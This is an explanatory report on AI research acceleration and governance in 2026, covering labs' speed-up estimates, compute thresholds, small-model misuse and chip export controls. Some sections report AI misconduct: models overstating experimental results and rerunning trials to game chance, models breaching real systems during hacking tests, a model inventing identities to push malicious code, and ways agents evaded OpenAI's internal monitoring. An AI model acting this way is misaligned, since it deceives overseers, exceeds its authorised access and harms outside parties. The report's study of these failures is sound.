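The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

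The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

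Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. If the information would help them, keeping it secret helps Anthropic keep its lead.

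Anthropic had also made the speed-up sound smaller in public than in its private estimates. In August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A government relying on the public version would have had a poor idea of how close the company was to its own threshold.

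That threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

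One objection is that Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's collection of short comments, points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and the frontier did not double its pace twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later, and coding agents may have played a smaller part than METR believes.

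The objection fits the public scores well, and it would also predict the lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry. It cannot explain the evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Someone who trusts METR's judgement should still think that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but the public index alone is weak support for that view.

### How fast researchers would have to work

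Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra attributes progress to more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half and compute keeps growing as before, compute still supplies half of the old total pace. To double the total, algorithms must then supply one and a half times the old total pace, which is three times what they supplied before.

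Better algorithms in turn require researchers' time and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra growth in experiment compute, tripling output requires speeding up researchers by a factor of 3² = 9. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that the necessary speed-up is four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

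The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. If researchers' time counted for 70% of research output, the ninefold speed-up would fall to about fivefold (3^(1/0.7) ≈ 4.8). Researchers are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Cotra's larger worry is that the gains compound, because better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. Naively extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year, but this leaves out the chips and time that experiments still need. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the most important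 evidence here. Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### OpenAI's record and Google's mixed account

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token at a time. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

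Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

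The apparent acceleration may be two years of delayed progress that OpenAI released at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining since 2024, and that the model at the kink in the curve was the first to combine the research OpenAI had done since then. The flat stretch before February supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the set of unseen text is small.

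Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for solving tasks. Capability indexes show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The loss record shows that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether AI caused the improvement.

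OpenAI's models can do some AI research. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from fairly loose instructions. But in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that no model in the family had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders,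 as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements may be about different things. A laboratory can release models more often without making faster progress, and Google's index may not have covered its most recent work. The October report at least shows that letting AI write most of the code does not by itself speed up progress, which is a reason to give less weight to the large figures laboratories publish for AI-written code.

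### A test of whether models can innovate alone

Epoch AI tested the narrower question of whether a model can invent a useful training method without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, without internet access, and asked for a new method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

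GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for its method's much slower training. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. When they made little progress, they repeated near-identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their working shows they knew this. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still did not match its results, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

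This is compatible with METR's finding. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A researcher who picks the ideas and checks the results can move much faster with an agent that writes the code, even if the agent would fail alone. Epoch's test does count against rapid compounding, because if people must check the work, the speed of their checking soon limits the pace. It used only one task and two models, though, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

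Inflated results also matter for loss of control. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that because developers are so uncertain about alignment, they must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors, to happen without human oversight. If researchers rely on a model's account of its own experiments, they could train a successor with faults that the account left out. As models produce more research, a competitive laboratory will be tempted to check it less carefully.

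### Have any leads grown?

By October 2026, faster research had not given Anthropic, the laboratory that sped up most, a growing lead, at least among released models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. After a year at about twice its old pace, Anthropic had at most drawn level with its rivals or slightly passed them.

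Open-weight developers kept up as well. If the frontier had moved at 1.4 times its old pace while they kept to theirs, a four-month lag would have grown to more than six months in a year. Epoch's average lag rose by only about a month between 2025 and 2026, and AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Open-weight developers must therefore have sped up too, whether by using AI in their own research, copying, or adding compute.

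All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration is visible only in data that include unreleased models, and that AI companies use their models with vastly more compute than customers do. A laboratory that kept its best models to itself for longer could build a lead that no public index would show, and rivals could not train on those models' outputs. The evidence so far shows that faster research has not produced a runaway leader, but it comes from a period when people still directed most of the work.

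### Tests that reached real systems

The clearest signs of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in 2026 came from the developers' own tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

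Other developers had similar failures. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny describes a separate AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI says it has found no evidence of harm. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

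These incidents happened where developers run very capable models on long, open-ended tasks, often with safeguards off, and sometimes before anyone else can use the model, when only the developer can notice the problem. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its strongest models.

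Developers are also the most likely to detect and disclose such failures, so the record makes the frontier look worse than it would if everyone kept logs. At least four companies had incidents, so the problem is not limited to the leading one. An open-weight model with similar skills could make the same mistake on the computer of someone who never notices. These failures probably appear first at the frontier, then can happen in more places as capable models spread.

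So far the harm has been limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to give an AI system power over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a reckless system should fail before it gets that power. The incidents weaken that argument somewhat, because a mistake in setting up a test gave models access that nobody had decided to grant them. However, a model that can enter a company's network is still far from being unstoppable.

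### A six-week delay

By autumn, some laboratory heads wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

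Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The effect is probably small because the delay affects only one stage of one model at one company, while Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

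The waiting period does better because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's own model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

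These results come from a model that assumes AI will greatly accelerate research, and their precision is illusory. A delay may also have benefits that the model leaves out. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to find a fault in how it monitors its models, that helps no matter how many days the delay adds to the overall timeline. But a delay by one laboratory gives the world very little extra time when others are close behind.

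### More developers, harder pauses

People who think that spread matters more base their first reply on that closeness. Even if the danger starts at the frontier, a laboratory's ability to slow down depends on how far behind the others are. If a rival is four months behind, a leader that stops for a year will probably fall to second place. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take a slowdown of many years, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough. His group therefore wants the United States to pause early to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails, the group wants the United States to keep developing AI as slowly as it can without losing to China.

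Every additional developer makes a joint pause harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 90% chance of agreeing to a pause and keeping to it, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do so is 0.9³, or 73%, with three developers and 35% with ten. Real decisions are not independent, and one developer's agreement can encourage others to agree. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day. But Washington and Beijing did not back it, and refusal can also spread.

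In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of the laboratories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. A treaty would also have to bind developers of open-weight models, since one of them could otherwise continue development and publish the resulting model.

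According to this reply, the danger remains at the frontier, but whether anyone can do something about it depends on how widely ability has spread. A wide lead gives the leading laboratory room to be careful, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted one. It also gives that laboratory more unchecked power, and nothing obliges it to use its lead for safety.

### Losing control without a leader

The other reply is that people could lose control even if no laboratory's model ever escaped. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes and purchases. As AI replaces people in these roles, that influence weakens, and the institutions can drift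 away from what people want even while each AI system does what its owner asks.

A state that depends on income tax has to keep its citizens working and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from a few companies running AI, it would have less reason to, much as some states that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence elections and laws, so people who lost economic influence could lose political influence too. This could happen without anyone intending it, because any firm or country that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply risks falling behind those that do not.

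On this account, the danger comes from wide adoption, and a pause at the frontier would not stop firms from replacing people with the models they already have. Vetting a few laboratories would not help either, since those models might pass every safety test.

This argument is harder to test than the one about automated research, because no benchmark measures how much influence people have over their institutions. The evidence of 2026 suggests the process has hardly begun. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on employment at their firms. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, for instance by taxing AI companies or keeping certain decisions in human hands, and they still have the voting power to do so.

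Kulveit and colleagues' account also depends on the frontier more than it first appears. Today's models cannot do most people's jobs unaided, and Epoch found that they could not do its own research to the standard it expects of its staff. Laboratories would have to build much better models before AI could make most workers unnecessary. If AI speeds up their research, they could do so long before voters and legislatures had learned to manage the models firms were using in 2026.

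## Training-compute thresholds and models that run on ordinary hardware

The European Union and California both define frontier models by a *training-compute threshold*, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which the developer has legal duties. This approach is based on the assumption that the models most in need of checking are the new ones trained with the most compute. A model that runs on a home computer usually falls far below the threshold, even if millions of people use it.

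### The numbers in the law

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 1,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵.

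The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

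California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, which first appeared in a 2023 executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked.

Training compute has practical advantages as a basis for a threshold. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Heim and Koessler add that such a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it usually ends up with a weaker model. A high compute threshold also exempts small firms, which cannot afford runs large enough to cross it.

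Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, compare it with three other things a threshold could count:

| What the threshold counts | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Staff or revenue | Before training | Can miss small but important firms such as DeepSeek |
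| Cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | A weak guide to risk that needs frequent updating |
| Ability of the model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Few tests are trustworthy enough |
| Impact of the model | Number of users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know it |

A law that wants a developer to take precautions during training can use only the first two.

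### Why the same compute buys more each year

A fixed line goes out of date because training becomes more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance:

*b = f_h(i)* and *p = f_a(b)*, so *p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *i* is spending, *b* is the number of operations and *p* is the model's performance. Better chips improve *f_h* and better algorithms improve *f_a*. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5.

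Reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data.

Suppose training a model to have some ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the requirement falls threefold each year. A developer that can use 10²⁶ operations has the ability now. One limited to 10²⁵ gets it after 2.1 years, and a university group limited to 10²³ gets it after 6.3 years. By then, the first developer can do with 10²⁶ operations what would take 10²⁹ with today's algorithms, so it has probably found newer abilities that nobody else has.

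Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to spread in the same way. Like Helen Toner, they want governments to use the time before that happens to prepare, but they also want oversight of the largest spenders.

The lead can be larger or smaller than this simple picture implies. Large companies have widened it by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret. It narrows where extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one gives its owner almost no advantage.

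The university group does not have to wait 6.3 years either. The basic model covers only developers who train their own AI models, but anyone can download one that a richer developer has published. This is one reason open-weight models have trailed the frontier by months, rather than the years suggested by training-cost calculations.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until 10²⁵ operations can do what once took 10²⁶ is:

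*t = log(10) / log(r)*

With *r* = 3, this gives 2.1 years. Pilz and colleagues cite image recognition, where the compute needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months).

| Rate of improvement | Compute needed halves every | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
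|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Language models, central estimate | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Language models, fast end | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| Language models, slow end | 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Central estimate, with algorithms improving three times as fast | 2.7 months | 23-fold | 9 months |

The best single estimate is therefore about 2.2 years, but it predates the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. The last row shows the possible effect of that speed-up, using Ajeya Cotra's estimate that doubling the overall pace would mean algorithms improve about three times as fast. Only the laboratory would benefit at first, because others would have to rediscover or copy its methods.

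GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model whose training passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations then would need about 2 × 10²³ in December 2026, one fiftieth of the threshold.

The EU's threshold also covers more models every year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 1.7 years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Many of these are now mid-tier models. The threshold therefore covers models well behind the frontier but misses models trained with less compute that can do what GPT-4 did.

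### Fraud and propaganda on a desktop computer

Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on one gaming graphics card trail the frontier by roughly six to twelve months. In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) asks what criminals could do with models of about this size, which Puri defines as having fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The size a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year, roughly from 2024 to 2025. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a modest standard even then.

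This tenfold fall is much faster than the threefold fall used above, but the two measure different things. Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, so a model ten times smaller trained on ten times as much text needs about the same compute. Puri's figure measures how quickly a given level of ability reaches ordinary computers, and gives little information about how quickly the compute needed to create it falls.

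Puri then estimated the compute needed for four kinds of harmful campaign, three of them based on real cases:

- **Fraudulent emails:** about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the American company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- **Propaganda:** about 65,000 posts in two weeks, the output of a network of 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum.
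- **Fake nude images:** about 100,000 pictures, of the kind that extortionists have made with an app called DeepNude.
- **Voice cloning:** a phone call in which software understands the victim and answers in a familiar voice within a second or two.

Puri measured how much computation each kind of text, image and sound required on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Because each campaign could vary in thousands of ways, Puri simulated different message lengths, image sizes and models, then widened the range of results tenfold at each end. A single V100 or an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, could handle most of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would cover the top of every range.

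A rough calculation makes the propaganda result easy to believe. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 65,000 posts of 75 tokens would need 65,000 × 75 × 14 billion, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is under 1% of what a V100 can do in two weeks.

A campaign needs more than compute, however. Puri's email simulation assumes that the fraudster has already broken into the company's email accounts. It also remains unproven that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully, though experiments offer partial support. In one, an open model with 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that persuaded people more than a human control group did. In others, people identified fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But writing a persuasive message for an experiment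 is much easier than getting a fraud past a suspicious accountant. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the leaderboard's tests.

### Why lawmakers cannot just lower the line

Governments could try to catch these uses by setting limits on much smaller amounts of compute. To see who else this would affect, Puri estimated what some legitimate work requires:

| Legitimate work | Trillions of operations |
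|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1 million to 10 million |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Recognising objects for four hours in a self-driving car | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Screening a day's email at a firm of 1,000 people | 100 to 1,000 |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |

Puri reports that each of these needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. That claim looks too strong for the last two rows. By the rough calculation above, the propaganda campaign needs about 70,000 trillion operations, far more than the call centre. The claim is much safer for the first two rows, which are enough to support the main conclusion. A limit low enough to stop the propaganda would also stop a biology laboratory from running a routine study of proteins.

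These figures measure the compute used to run models, which training thresholds do not count. Lowering a training threshold to cover small models would impose duties on universities and small companies, while fraudsters could keep using the copies they had already downloaded. The EU, for example, would have to lower its threshold more than a hundredfold to include the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that model, which learned from 2 trillion tokens, took about 8 × 10²² operations.

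### A first filter

Heim and Koessler would say that this criticism mistakes the purpose of thresholds. They think a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine which precautions its developer must take. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a 2025 paper on ways around the rules, similarly attributes the popularity of thresholds to their being an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems. Bommasani and colleagues are more critical, but they also conclude that training compute works best as a cheap first screen.

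The hacking record of 2026 supports this defence. Claude Mythos Preview came from one of the largest developers, almost five months before anyone could download a comparable model. Regulators who started with the largest training runs would probably have found it in time to warn defenders. But by the end of August people had copies of GLM-5.3 on their own computers, and a threshold could do nothing about those copies.

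Regulators need some way to choose which models to examine closely. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. They could examine a handful of new models closely, but not the tens that now exceed 10²⁵ operations of training compute.

Raising the threshold would help with that. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It planned a review for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. If the threshold had risen fourfold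 a year since GPT-4's release, it would now be about 2 × 10²⁷.

Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let small training runs produce more capable models, which favours lowering it. Evidence that models above the threshold are fairly harmless, or that society has learned to withstand them, favours raising it. If the purpose is to find new dangers first, a higher threshold is better, because new abilities are unlikely to appear first in a model that only matches last year's best.

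The EU can also correct the threshold's mistakes. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its test results, its access to tools or its number of users, including whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. That provision could cover a popular mid-tier model, but not one that people run privately.

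Some new dangers could still come from models trained with far less compute than any plausible threshold. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor developed by Google DeepMind, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, 100,000 times fewer than the EU's threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help with biological weapons. Laws on laboratories and DNA orders are better suited to that risk than rules about large training runs.

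Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's rules may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. If regulators enforce that reading, a training-compute threshold could apply to the models most relevant to loss of control, which laboratories use in their own research before anyone outside can test them.

### Rules for companies, agents and cloud services

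Even a well-chosen threshold relies on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this is becoming less true. They describe three ways to get more from a model after its release.

Users can give a model more compute while it works, for example by letting it think for longer or combining many attempts at an answer. With one such technique, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini, which is otherwise much stronger. Users can also build software around a model, as the attackers in Taiwan did when they used agent frameworks to coordinate their break-ins. A government or company can also combine a model with something the developer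 never had, such as classified data on software flaws.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. California's threshold of 10²⁶ falls inside that range, so these improvements could make a model well below the threshold as capable as one above it.

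Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that thresholds count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. That reason has weakened since reasoning models arrived, because developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. The EU's approach of adding up all the compute used before release has held up better, although it still leaves out whatever users do afterwards.

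Goemans and colleagues would keep rules on models and add others, including some that apply to the whole company. These would require a safety team, internal reporting channels and a review before the company lets a model use more computing time to answer. California's revenue test is a small step in this direction. Company-wide rules suit the risk of losing control of a model inside a laboratory, because they can cover staff's daily use of unreleased models. They do much less about open-weight models, whose developers can't control how people use them. Licences could also protect large companies from smaller competitors.

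Other rules could require each agent to carry an identifier showing who is responsible for it, and could limit which systems it may enter. An identifier would help a bank trace a faulty agent to the customer who sent it. Criminals would leave theirs out, so identifiers would protect the bank from them only if it refused agents without one.

Cloud companies could also check their customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns in their compute use. A customer who ran a model for days to search other people's software for flaws might stand out, particularly if an automated filter had also flagged the content. Goemans and colleagues doubt this would be easy, because privacy law may forbid it, legitimate security testers behave in much the same way, and heavy use may soon be too common to look suspicious.

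Critics argue that regulators should concentrate on the underlying model because it still limits what better software or extra compute can achieve. Many of the most impressive systems have used a frontier model or one close to it. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as widely available models improve, even if the best results still come from frontier models. Critics also say that the alternatives are premature and would spread regulators too thinly. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, so this is a serious objection to adopting all the alternatives at once. It is a less serious objection to company-wide rules, which require inspectors to visit a few firms.

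None of these rules applies to someone who runs a small model at home and uses it to write fraudulent emails. Puri recommends making the targets harder to harm, as do Goemans and colleagues. For example, a company could require staff to confirm any large transfer by calling a number already on file. That would help against the kind of fraud that Ubiquiti suffered, whether the emails came from a person, a frontier model or a small model on a laptop.

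## US chip export controls on China

Export controls act earlier than training thresholds, restricting the chips a developer needs instead of putting duties on the developer. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules many times. A shortage of chips could slow the development of China's best models, the spread of mid-tier models around the world, or the use of AI in China's economy, and the evidence differs for each.

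### From selling chips to renting them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make chips. Officials said China could use these to design weapons and speed up military decisions. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States needed to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

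Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, such as the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later, and the new limits covered the H800. Chinese companies had already bought many H800s by then. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them.

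In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, with conditions that varied by group of countries. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule aimed to keep adversaries from getting what they need to train advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one.

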